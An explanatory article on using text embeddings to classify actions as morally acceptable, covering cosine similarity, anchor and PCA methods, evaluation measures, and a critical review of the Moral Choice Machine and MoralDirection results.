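# Classifying actions and statements as morally acceptable or unacceptable with text embeddings

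## How text becomes numbers, and what a moral label records

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, sentence or longer passage. Texts that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, so a program can compare meanings by arithmetic. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists search, document grouping and duplicate detection as typical uses. Since 2019, researchers have also tried using embeddings to predict whether people would find conduct morally acceptable. They turn a short description of the conduct, such as "help a friend" or "steal a car", into a vector and base the prediction on that vector.

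Attempts to classify text as morally acceptable or unacceptable range from *The Moral Choice Machine*, which compares a question with a "yes" and a "no" answer, to Delphi, a later system whose critics and makers disagreed over whether it described moral opinion or prescribed it. They all depend on how they turn text into numbers and on what is recorded in the human judgements used to check their results.

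### Learning from the company words keep

The numbers come from a training process based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar distributions in text have related meanings. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) credits this idea to 1950s work by the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth.

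The skip-gram method, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced, turns the hypothesis into a guessing exercise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with the words "the man loves his son". Given the middle word "loves", the model has to assign a high probability to the words up to two places away: "the", "man", "his" and "son". To get the probabilities, the program multiplies the vector for "loves" with the vector of each candidate neighbour, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product. A function called softmax converts the dot products into probabilities, and training adjusts the vectors so that the real neighbours become more probable. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) states the quantity to maximise, for a text of T words and a window of c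 words on either side:

(1/T) × Σ (t = 1 to T) Σ (j = −c to c, j ≠ 0) log p(word at t + j | word at t)

Two words that appear near the same words end up with similar vectors, because similar numbers work well for predicting the same neighbours. The procedure includes no definitions of words or judgements of the things they name.

This is awkward for ethics, because words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts. People write both "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", an example from *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), and they write about both good days and bad days. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of some words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors (*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, 2016). The closest word to "east" was "west", and the neighbours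 of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Nguyen and colleagues found that, with ordinary skip-gram vectors, a pair of synonyms scored as more similar than a pair of antonyms only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted GloVe embeddings by pushing known antonyms apart and pulling known synonyms together, which raised the correlation of the embeddings' similarities with human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. This method needs a list of opposites. Dictionaries give "bad" and "evil" as opposites of "good", but they don't give opposites for actions such as "read your sister's diary".

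Word vectors of this kind have a second weakness: every sense of a word shares one vector, so "kill" has the same vector in "kill time" and "kill people". Newer language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a word's vector afresh from the sentence around it. Classifying a whole sentence still requires combining its word vectors into one, and simply averaging them works badly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, measured how well similarities between sentence vectors followed human ratings on seven test sets, with 100 as a perfect score. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, below the 61.32 of averaged GloVe vectors, an older and much simpler technique.

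Sentence-BERT is trained on pairs of sentences. Two copies of BERT with identical weights turn the two sentences into vectors u and v. A small classifier then takes u, v and the difference between them, and predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Training on about a million labelled pairs raised the score to 74.89. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into 512 numbers, scored 71.22 on the same tests. *The Moral Choice Machine* uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, and later work by the same group uses Sentence-BERT.

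Better-trained encoders still have trouble with opposites. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used MPNet, a strong sentence encoder, to measure how similar other sentences were to "Global warming is real", on a scale where 1 is the maximum. "Global warming is a hoax", which contradicts it, scored 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agrees with it. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of one task) on negated and hedged sentences changed the scores to 0.39 and 0.85, but slightly reduced performance on general tests. Most encoders in the moral experiments had no such fine-tuning, and a moral verdict often depends on a single "not".

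### Cosine similarity

The scale in that comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, take the dot product and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

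Suppose that embeddings had just two numbers, the first for how much a sentence concerns theft and the second for how strongly it approves. "Stealing is fine" might be (4, 1) and "Stealing is wrong" (4, −1). Their dot product is 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 15, and each vector has length √17, so the cosine is 15/17, or 0.88. "Gardening is fine" might be (0, 1), which has length 1. Its dot product with "Stealing is fine" is 1, so the cosine is 1/√17, or 0.24. "Stealing is fine" is therefore closer to the sentence that contradicts it than to the one that shares its approval, because topic outweighs approval in the dot product. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

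### Four ways from a vector to a verdict

One way is to compare the text with anchors, meaning texts whose standing the researcher takes as given. The ancestor of this approach is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair one idea with another. For a word w and two sets of anchor words A and B, the association is

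s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means w is nearer to A, and a negative value means it is nearer to B. To compare two groups of words, Caliskan and colleagues took the difference between the groups' average associations and divided it by the standard deviation across all the words. With pleasant words as A and unpleasant words as B, flowers scored 1.50 standard deviations higher than insects. For male and female names, with career words as A and family words as B, the difference was 1.81. These figures may be too large, because *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

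The subtraction cancels out whatever w has in common with both anchor sets. If "fine" is (0, 1) and "wrong" is (0, −1) in the toy example, "Stealing is fine" scores just under 0.5 and "Stealing is wrong" gets the same number with a minus sign, even though the cosine between the two sentences is 0.88. *The Moral Choice Machine* uses the same subtraction, with sentences instead of words.

A researcher can also look for a direction, a line through the embedding space along which acceptability varies, and measure how far along it each text falls. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, took the leading direction m from a set of selected actions and defined the moral score of a text with embedding u as the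 dot product u · m. If m were (0, 1) in the toy example, the sentences about stealing would score 1 and −1. But PCA uses no labels, so its leading direction measures acceptability only if the input texts differ in acceptability more than in anything else. On the three toy sentences, it returns a line about 17 degrees off the theft axis, which mostly measures topic.

With labelled examples, researchers can train a classifier to pick out the property they want, even if it isn't the one that varies most. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier's output matches the labels. When the vectors come from inside a model that stays unchanged, researchers call the classifier a linear probe. In fine-tuning, training changes the model as well.

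Probes can recover information that cosine similarity misses. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, drew 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from the lexical database WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and kept the training and test words separate. In the middle layers of three language models, the cosine similarities of synonyms and antonyms were almost identical. Yet a probe on the largest model, Llama 3.1, recognised antonyms with an accuracy of up to 0.98, compared with 0.20 for guessing among the five classes. The vectors therefore contain information about opposition, but as Diera and Scherp also caution, a probe shows only a correlation and does not establish that the model uses that information.

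Anchors, PCA and linear classifiers all project a vector onto a direction. For anchors, when every vector is scaled to length 1, the score is the dot product of w with a single vector, the average of A minus the average of B. The direction comes from a word list for anchors, from the spread of the texts for PCA, and from people's labels for linear classifiers.

Clustering groups nearby vectors without using anchors or labels. In the most common method, k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres in the space, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The groups have no names, so a person has to inspect them, and they may not correspond to moral categories. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means to group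 scenarios about the same action, such as stealing, and uses human judgements to determine which scenarios are acceptable.

### Yardsticks

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, means little unless we know what guessing would score. With equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable items, guessing scores 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of the items are acceptable, a program that always answers "acceptable" scores 80 per cent. Some tests count an item only when two linked answers are both correct, so guessing scores 25 per cent. On one such test, where the queries and documents differ by a negation, Truong and colleagues report 8.1 per cent for MPNet, far worse than guessing.

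When both the moral score and the human judgement are numbers, researchers usually report Pearson correlation, or r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. It equals the cosine between the two lists after each list's average is subtracted from its values. Caliskan and colleagues used a variant of their association score to predict the share of women in 50 occupations and got r = 0.90 against United States labour statistics. A high r can overstate how well a method works. A test list that runs from "murder" to "smile" is much easier to order than a list of borderline cases. Also, r doesn't depend on where zero lies, so a method that rates every action as acceptable, with murder slightly less acceptable than the rest, can still correlate well.

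For clusters the common measure is the Adjusted Rand Index. Go through every pair of texts and check whether the clusters and the labels agree on keeping the pair together or apart. The share of agreements is the raw index. Then correct for luck:

adjusted index = (raw − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance)

Agreement adjusted for chance is 0 when it is no better than chance and 1 when the match is perfect. If raw agreement is 0.80 and chance alone would produce 0.60, the adjusted value is 0.50.

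### What a moral label records

All three yardsticks compare the machine's output with labels that people supplied, and those labels record different things. The simplest records one annotator's view. It is easy to collect, but it also reflects that person's upbringing and mood. A majority label records the most common answer among several people. Morlat and colleagues had 101 participants mark scenarios as blame, neutral or support, and scored their system against the majority. For a farmer who shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night, the most common answer drew 59 per cent and the other two drew 24 and 18, but the majority label leaves out this disagreement.

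Schramowski and colleagues kept more of the information by asking 29 people moral questions and recording the share of "yes" answers, so an action could score anything from 0 to 1. A community vote, such as an online forum's verdict on a member's account of a quarrel, includes far more people, but they choose whether to take part and usually hear only one side. The wording of the question also affects the answer. *The Moral Choice Machine* averages over ten phrasings because "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" can call for different answers.

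These labels record what some people thought, at some time, about a short text. No label by itself shows that an act is right. Majorities have approved of slavery, and a larger sample would only have measured that approval more precisely. Schramowski and colleagues accept this limit in their own method, writing that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong". An accuracy of 95 per cent on moral labels therefore measures agreement with the labellers.

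Some labels record the kind of moral concern instead of a verdict. Burning a flag, for example, is a matter of loyalty both for people who condemn it and for people who defend it. Most of these labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several collaborators developed from 2004 onwards to describe how moral judgement varies between cultures and political camps. Its five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. In American surveys, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over the five. The theory describes what people care about, not what they ought to care about, and psychologists still argue over whether the list is complete.

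### Validity, ambiguity, generalisation

A score is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for the habit of treating a convenient geometric quantity, usually cosine similarity, as a measure of a social concept without checking that it is one. A valid score should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not simply follow topic, style or length (discriminant validity). They also argue mathematically that training without labels cannot by itself separate the wanted property from the unwanted ones. The proof assumes an idealised model of how texts arise, so it identifies a risk but does not establish that any particular encoder has this problem.

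Valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a text sounds, is the most troublesome confound for moral scores. On the Word Embedding Association Test, flower names are closer to pleasant words than insect names are, but this difference isn't a moral one. Telling a patient that she is dying may be right even though it sounds grim, and a description of someone charming a lonely widow out of her savings can sound pleasant until the last few words. Names can also affect the score. Caliskan and colleagues found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, so a score built on the same vectors could rate the same act differently depending on who performs it.

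Ambiguous cases are those where people disagree, or where the text leaves out facts that would settle the matter. A single score represents these cases badly, because a score in the middle of the scale can mean that everyone finds an act unremarkable, or that half find it admirable and half outrageous. Li and colleagues point to a growing body of research that treats such disagreement as information about the text rather than annotator error. Training on majority labels discards this information.

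A method generalises if it still works on wording, topics and languages that its makers did not use to build it. When Diera and Scherp put their word pairs into a new sentence template, the probe's average accuracy across the layers of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although the best layer stayed accurate. Performance can also fall when the topic changes. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT to judge whether two arguments about gun control, gay marriage or the death penalty made the same point for the same reason. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.74 when the training data covered all three topics, but 0.51 when they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third.

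## The Moral Choice Machine: comparing a question with "yes" and "no"

In 2019 Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and two colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt applied the anchor method to whole sentences. They compared a question about an action with two anchors, a "yes" answer and a "no" answer. If the embedding of "Should I murder people?" is closer to "No, you should not" than to "Yes, you should", murder counts as a "don't". They called the method the Moral Choice Machine, which is also the title of both their conference paper and a longer article from 2020.

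The group behind the Moral Choice Machine claims that collections of text contain "recoverable and accurate imprints" of people's moral choices. They had in mind deontological ethics, the family of theories about which acts are morally required, forbidden or permitted. The calculation does not apply rules or weigh reasons, so the claim depends on how well the scores match moral judgements from other sources.

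### From an action to a score

The Moral Choice Machine first puts the action into ten question templates. Seven begin with "Is it" and continue with "okay to", "allowed to", "recommended to", "desired to", "polite to", "good behaviour to" or "exemplary to". The other three begin with "Should I", "Shall I" and "May I". Each question has two possible answers that match its grammar, such as "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not".

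The Universal Sentence Encoder then turns the question into a vector q, the positive answer into a vector a and the negative answer into a vector b. The score for one template is

score(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

If the question has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "yes" and 0.36 with "no", its score is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, which leans towards "don't". The action's moral score is the average of these scores over the ten templates.

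The method assumes that a fitting answer lies closer to its question than an unfitting one. The encoder's training gives this assumption some support. In *Universal Sentence Encoder*, Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe training it on several tasks at once, including one with conversational remarks and their replies, and on text that includes web question-and-answer pages. But a reply can suit a question in topic and tone and still be the wrong answer.

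The answers, such as "Yes, it is", never mention the action, so for any one template the line from "no" to "yes" is the same for every action. The score measures how far the question lies along that line. Averaging over the templates mixes different kinds of approval. Eating bread is allowed, but few people would call it exemplary, so a low average could mean that an action is forbidden or only that it is unremarkable.

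Before turning to morals, the researchers tried the subtraction on gender stereotypes. For questions such as "Was the plumber here today?", they compared "Yes, she was" with "Yes, he was". "Nurse" scored 0.724 towards "she" and "plumber" 0.575 towards "he", in line with earlier findings on word vectors. Such results can depend heavily on wording. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same encoder associates men's names with careers and women's names with family. With single words the effect was 0.02 standard deviations, almost zero. When they put the words into bland sentences such as "This is …", it rose to 0.83. They warn that such findings may not hold beyond the words and sentences tested, and that cosine similarity may not suit sentence encoders. Using ten templates somewhat reduces the influence of any one phrasing,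 but all ten are short questions with the same structure. Later rewording tests on large language models vary the text much more.

### One hundred verbs

For the main test, the group needed a list of actions they could treat as known to be acceptable or unacceptable. They started with about 20,000 verbs from word vectors trained on Google News. For each verb they computed the word-level association score of Caliskan and colleagues, using words such as "love", "honest", "diamond" and "vacation" as positive anchors and words such as "murder", "cancer", "poverty" and "vomit" as negative ones. The 50 verbs with the highest scores became the "dos" and the 50 with the lowest became the "don'ts".

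The Moral Choice Machine separated the dos from the don'ts fairly well. The dos had a mean moral score of −0.007 and the don'ts a mean of −0.369. Across all 100 verbs, the moral score correlated with the word-level association score at r = 0.73.

Some figures in the 2020 article are inconsistent. It describes the overall mean of −0.188 as consistent with a dividing line between the groups at about −0.02, and its table lists −0.076 as the lowest score of any verb, which is impossible if the don'ts average −0.369. The scale probably changed between papers. The abstract of the 2019 paper describes adding up the ten template scores, while the 2020 article averages them, and the 2019 scores are ten times as large. For example, "smile" scores 0.348 in the 2019 paper and 0.034 in the 2020 article. The 2019 paper puts the dividing line near −0.2, which matches the mean of −0.188. Schramowski, Turan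 and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, give the means for the same encoder as −0.018 overall, −0.001 for the dos and −0.037 for the don'ts. The 2020 article apparently converted the scores and the dividing line but not the means.

On either scale, the dividing line is below zero, so the sign of a score is not a reliable verdict. The average "do" scores slightly below zero, so treating every negative score as a "no" would misclassify roughly half of the verbs on the approved list. Moving the line to the overall mean greatly reduces the errors, but about 15 per cent of the verbs would still be misclassified if the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the published mean and spread.

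A bigger problem is that the test compares the moral score with a measure of valence. The researchers chose the verbs for their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, and no one judged whether the actions were right or wrong. The dos include "brunch", "picnic", "sightsee" and "twinkle". The don'ts include "murder" and "torture", but also "rot", "suppurate", "miscount" and "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame. Seventeen of the 100 verbs, including "hug", "love", "murder" and "poison", also appear in the anchor lists, which raises their association scores because every word has a cosine of 1 with itself.

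*The Moral Choice Machine* checks the lists a second time with AFINN, a dictionary that rates words from −5 to 5. AFINN covers only 43 of the 100 verbs. Among these, the dos average 2.34 and the don'ts −2.37. But AFINN also rates valence, which the researchers had used to choose the words, so the check confirms only that the lists contain pleasant and unpleasant words.

The correlation of 0.73 is also little evidence that the method can tell a bad act from a slightly worse one. The verbs come from the two ends of a very long list, with none from the middle. If we replaced the association scores with 1 for every "do" and 0 for every "don't", their correlation with the moral score would still be about 0.72, judging from the published means and spreads. The gap between the two groups can therefore account for nearly all of the 0.73.

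### From verbs to phrases

Single verbs leave out most of what matters in a moral judgement, so the 2020 article adds objects and circumstances. Some of the results are impressive for a method that uses no moral labels. It ranks "kill time" as the most acceptable kind of killing, followed by "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos", "kill" and "kill people". Helping coworkers scores higher than helping a thief, and having a gun to hunt animals scores higher than having one to kill people.

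We can compare some of these scores with people's answers, which Schramowski and colleagues collected for their later work from 29 people in Darmstadt and 234 people online. In the last two columns of the table, 1 means that everyone answered "yes" and −1 means that everyone answered "no".

| Action | Moral score | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.036 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Have fun | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
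| Kill time | 0.009 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Have a gun to kill people | −0.039 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Kill people | −0.047 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Harm people | −0.058 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The exception is eating meat. People in Darmstadt were evenly divided on it and about nine in ten people online approved, but the method places it just below killing people. "Eat animal products" has the lowest score of all the phrases in the article's ranking, at −0.061. This doesn't reflect a principled objection to meat, since "be vegetarian" (−0.046) and "eat bread" (−0.041) also rank among the 25 worst actions. So do "pursue the truth", "trust humans" and "marry a man". "Torture prisoners" (0.003) and "torture myself" are among the 25 best. The researchers suggest that "torture myself" might make sense in the context of sport, but they don't offer a similar explanation for "torture prisoners".

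They conclude that the method can rank versions of the same action but doubt that it can compare unrelated ones. The arithmetic partly supports this. Every question about eating shares a verb, and if that verb shifts all their scores towards "no", the shift largely cancels out when we compare one kind of eating with another. But some rankings within a verb are also strange. "Eat dirt" scores above "eat bread", "drink alcohol" above "drink water", and "torture prisoners" well above "torture people".

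A smaller demonstration in the article shows how much cosine similarity reflects mere relatedness. The researchers ranked several answers by their similarity to a question, without subtracting anything. For "What is good behaviour?", "Love your parents" scored 0.29, "Do charitable work" 0.25, "Skip school" 0.22 and "Rob a bank" 0.10. The order is sensible, although skipping school scores very close to charitable work. For "What to put in the toaster?", bread came first with 0.62, but "my hamster" still scored 0.39, higher than any of the answers about good behaviour.

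### Harming nice people

The most revealing failure in the article involves a single action. "Harm people" has a score of −0.058, one of the lowest. The researchers then added compliments to the victims:

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.0261 |
| Harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.0213 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.0191 |

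Adding one adjective makes the score 40 per cent less negative, and adding seven makes it positive. The last version scores between "travel to Germany" (0.021) and "travel to Finland" (0.018). Most people would say that the victims' good qualities make the harm no better, and perhaps worse.

Part of the reason is how the encoder builds a sentence vector. For the verb and phrase tests, the group used a version that, as Cer and colleagues explain, averages the vectors of all the words and all pairs of neighbouring words, then passes the average through a neural network. A simplified example that ignores the pairs and the network shows the effect of averaging. Suppose "harm" contributes −1 to the score, each kind adjective +0.3 and every other word 0. "Should I harm people?" has four words, so its average is −1/4, or −0.25. With one adjective, the average is (−1 + 0.3)/5, or −0.14. With all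 seven adjectives and an "and", the question has twelve words and the average is (−1 + 2.1)/12, or +0.09. The share of "harm" in the average has shrunk from a quarter to a twelfth, and the adjectives' combined positive contribution is now larger than its negative one.

The word pairs could in principle capture who does what to whom, but the adjectives break up the most important pair, "harm people", leaving "harm good" and "funny people".

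Averaging is probably only part of the explanation. The encoder also has a transformer version, which, like BERT, takes context into account before adding the word vectors together. *The Moral Choice Machine* reports that the two versions gave only slightly different moral scores in the verb and phrase tests. With any encoder, the formula measures the overall similarity between a question and two stock answers, without giving the verb priority over the description of the victim. The researchers also report trouble with negation.

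The adjective example separates valence from morality, which the verb test could not do. In the verb lists, pleasant words and approved acts almost always go together, so measuring either valence or morality would give similar results. In the adjective example, the act stays the same while the wording becomes more pleasant, and the score rises. The method therefore fails this test, which is the right kind but covers only one action.

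### Five centuries of text

The original encoder's training text is not public, so the group could not trace a strange score to its source. For the 2020 article, they retrained the encoder on seven collections of text that they could inspect: Reuters news from three periods, British Library books from three periods, and a mixture of religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries. They started from the existing transformer version and trained it for a million steps on predicting the sentences before and after a given sentence, and another million on a classification task with labelled data. They then recomputed the moral scores and ranked the phrases, with rank 1 as the most acceptable of at least 124.

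| Corpus | Sentences | "Kill time" | "Kill people" | "Go to church" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 1987 | 0.1 million | 51 | 107 | 94 (phrase absent) |
| News, 1996–97 | 11.7 million | 76 | 123 | 19 |
| News, 2008–09 | 12.1 million | 1 | 84 | 27 |
| Religious texts and constitutions | 0.2 million | 16 | 67 | 11 |
| Books, 1510–1699 | 1.4 million | 63 | 75 | 110 |
| Books, 1700–1799 | 3.4 million | 79 | 98 | 73 |
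| Books, 1800–1899 | 230.6 million | 24 | 122 | 57 |

The researchers interpret the differences as changes in values. "Go to church" ranks high in the religious and constitutional texts. "Become a good parent" ranks third and first in the two older news collections but ninth in the news of 2008–09, where "go to work" and "go to school" are near the top. These interpretations are plausible, but many other results in the same rankings are implausible. In books from the Reformation era, "go to church" ranks 110th, "torture my friend" is among the five best actions, and "drink water" is among the five worst. In the religious and constitutional texts, "be moral" ranks 121st, far below "kill people" at 67th. The researchers state that killing people is rated extremely negative in all the sources, but a rank of 67 is near the middle of the list.

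Many of the phrases never occur in the corpus whose morals they are meant to reveal. The researchers marked a phrase as absent if its action and context never appeared together within two consecutive sentences. In the news from 1987, four of the five highest-ranked phrases are absent, including "love my colleagues" and "help coworkers". "Divorce my wife" is near the bottom of the same list even though the verb "divorce" doesn't occur in the corpus. "Travel to Germany" ranks second in the religious and constitutional texts, though they never mention such a trip.

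A phrase that is absent from the corpus still gets a score because the retrained encoder keeps much of what it learned from the original web text, and because retraining on other sentences shifts the vectors of the words in the phrase. Either effect can change a ranking even if no one in the corpus expressed an opinion about the phrase. The article notes that scores change whether or not the phrases occur, and leaves the explanation to future work.

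The corpora also differ in topic and size, not only in values. News agencies report killings and divorces, for example, but seldom advise readers to greet their guests. The largest collection has almost 1,400 times as many sentences as the religious and constitutional one, although the number of training steps was the same. Retraining can also shift the whole scale. In the religious and constitutional texts, the lowest-ranked phrase, "go to sleep", still has a positive score of 0.025, so every action on the list would be acceptable if judged by the sign of its score.

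A change of score between two corpora is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a change in morals. Retraining the encoder on several random samples from the same period would show how far the ranks move by chance. If "kill time" can jump from 76th to 1st between two samples of the same year's news, its jump between 1997 and 2008 is not evidence of a moral change. It would also help to keep only phrases that are common in every corpus. The article's steadiest result comes from its largest collection, the books of the nineteenth century. The phrases about marrying keep the same order in every decade, though their scores rise and fall. Even this stability could come partly from the encoder that all the decades started from.

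### A better encoder

*BERT has a Moral Compass* keeps the verbs, questions and formula but replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with Sentence-BERT. The scores of the two groups of verbs are then much further apart. The dos average 0.041 and the don'ts −0.163, so the typical "do" now has a positive score. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a well-placed dividing line leaves about 4 per cent of the verbs on the wrong side, down from about 15 per cent. The correlation with the word-level association score rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

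Schramowski, Turan and their co-authors conclude that better language models also represent moral values better. But they still compare the scores with closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, so the higher correlation mainly shows that the new scores follow valence more closely. The earlier objection also applies, because a label that only marks each action as a "do" or a "don't" would give a correlation of about 0.87.

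The results for phrases are more mixed, because the new encoder corrects some of the old errors and introduces others. "Become a good parent" and "be a good person" replace "travel to Finland" and "travel to Italy" among the ten best actions. "Eat meat" and "pursue the truth" are no longer among the ten worst, but "waste time", which the old encoder ranked among the 25 best actions, now has the lowest score (−0.265). "Trust strangers", "blame the media", "waste energy" and "waste money" come next. All five score below "harm people" (−0.213), and "kill people" isn't among the ten worst. Comparisons between unrelated actions thus remain unreliable.

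The question-and-answer format also requires every text to be turned into a question with a matching pair of answers. This works for "kill time" but is awkward for a statement or a longer description, and Schramowski and colleagues later cited this requirement as a reason for moving beyond the format. *BERT has a Moral Compass* already tries an alternative without answers, using PCA to look for a moral direction among the embeddings of the questions.

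## MoralDirection: one axis from "don't" to "do"

The PCA experiment developed into a method called MoralDirection, which Schramowski and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. MoralDirection uses a single line through the embedding space of Sentence-BERT, with verbs such as "murder" near one end and "congratulate" near the other. A phrase's moral score is its position along that line. The method can score text in any form, even an unfinished sentence.

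The idea comes from research on gender in word vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vectors of paired words, such as "he" and "she", and used PCA to find the direction the differences shared. Subtraction removes most of what the two words have in common and leaves mostly gender. Actions rarely come in such pairs. No verb, for example, differs from "steal" only in being morally acceptable. Schramowski and colleagues therefore ran PCA on the embeddings of the actions themselves.

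### Building the axis

The researchers took verbs from the Moral Choice Machine's lists of dos and don'ts and added others that fall between the two. The article gives the total as 54, but its supplement lists 64. Of the 64, 24 are pleasant, such as "smile", "hug" and "thank", and 24 are harmful, such as "kill", "slander" and "pollute". The other 16 are mostly neutral, such as "eat" and "travel", but they include "steal" and "lie".

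They put each verb into the ten question templates of the Moral Choice Machine, computed a Sentence-BERT embedding for every question and averaged the ten embeddings. That gave them one vector per verb. PCA then finds the vector m, of length 1, along which the verb vectors spread out most. For a phrase with embedding u, the researchers divided the dot product u · m by the largest absolute score in the study, which belongs to "kill people":

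score(u) = (u · m) / |u(kill people) · m|

"Kill people" therefore scores exactly −1. PCA finds a line but doesn't determine which end means "do", because m and −m capture the same spread, so the researchers had to choose. Standard PCA also measures positions from the average of its inputs, so zero is the average of the chosen verbs, which isn't necessarily where people are indifferent.

The explained variance is the variance along m divided by the total variance in all directions. For the chosen verbs it was 25.64 per cent, so about three-quarters of the variation lies in other directions, although Schramowski and colleagues call this figure "the majority of variance". It is still a large share for one direction, since each would account for less than 2 per cent if 64 vectors spread out evenly in all the directions available to them. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first direction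 explained only 12.11 per cent and the second 7.86 per cent, and the researchers found no single direction that stood out.

A high explained variance means the verbs differ a lot along m. To find out whether that difference is related to morality, the researchers needed to compare the scores with people's answers.

### Asking people

Twenty-nine students in Darmstadt, aged 18 to 35, answered 117 questions such as "Should I kill time?" by pressing a key for yes or no within five seconds. Twenty-three questions were about a verb alone, 82 added a context to a verb, and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", which mean little without a context.

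The researchers then put the same questions to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded participants who failed control questions or gave the same answer to most questions, which left 234 people from ten countries. They had hoped to recruit from every continent, but about nine in ten participants lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada, and only five lived in Africa.

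The moral scores correlated with the students' answers at r = 0.78 and with the online answers at r = 0.79, so a linear fit to the scores explains about 61 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The same procedure with averaged GloVe vectors gave only a weak correlation. It made little difference whether the researchers scored a phrase as a question, as an average over the ten templates, or on its own.

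The researchers also used the students' answers to test whether context changes a moral judgement, but their method was almost certain to show that it does. The test ranks the differences between a verb and its phrases by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The researchers took absolute values first, which made every difference positive, so their reported total of 2,278 is the highest possible for 67 differences. Their conclusion is still correct, since the students' answers averaged −0.9 for killing and 0.3 for killing time, on a scale from −1 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes).

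### Where the scores and people disagree

The article lists the scores and both sets of answers for 26 actions, including these:

| Action | Moral score | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
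| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Harming people | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

MoralDirection avoids some of the earlier method's odd results, and harming people now scores close to the bottom. But eating meat gets the same score as stealing. Adding "old people" to "helping" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, although people approve of both about equally. Having a gun for self-defence scores the same as stealing money. Most of the students also rejected having the gun, but the online participants were evenly divided, so no score could have matched both groups.

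The list also shows how a high correlation can hide poor rankings. These are the correlations within parts of it, calculated from the published figures:

| Actions included | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Only those most people approved of | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Only those most people rejected | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The score doesn't predict which of the approved actions people approved of more, though it helps somewhat in ranking the rejected ones. Each group has only 10 to 15 actions, and correlations usually fall when the range of values is narrower. Even so, nearly all of the overall agreement between the score and people's ratings comes from the difference between approved and rejected actions.

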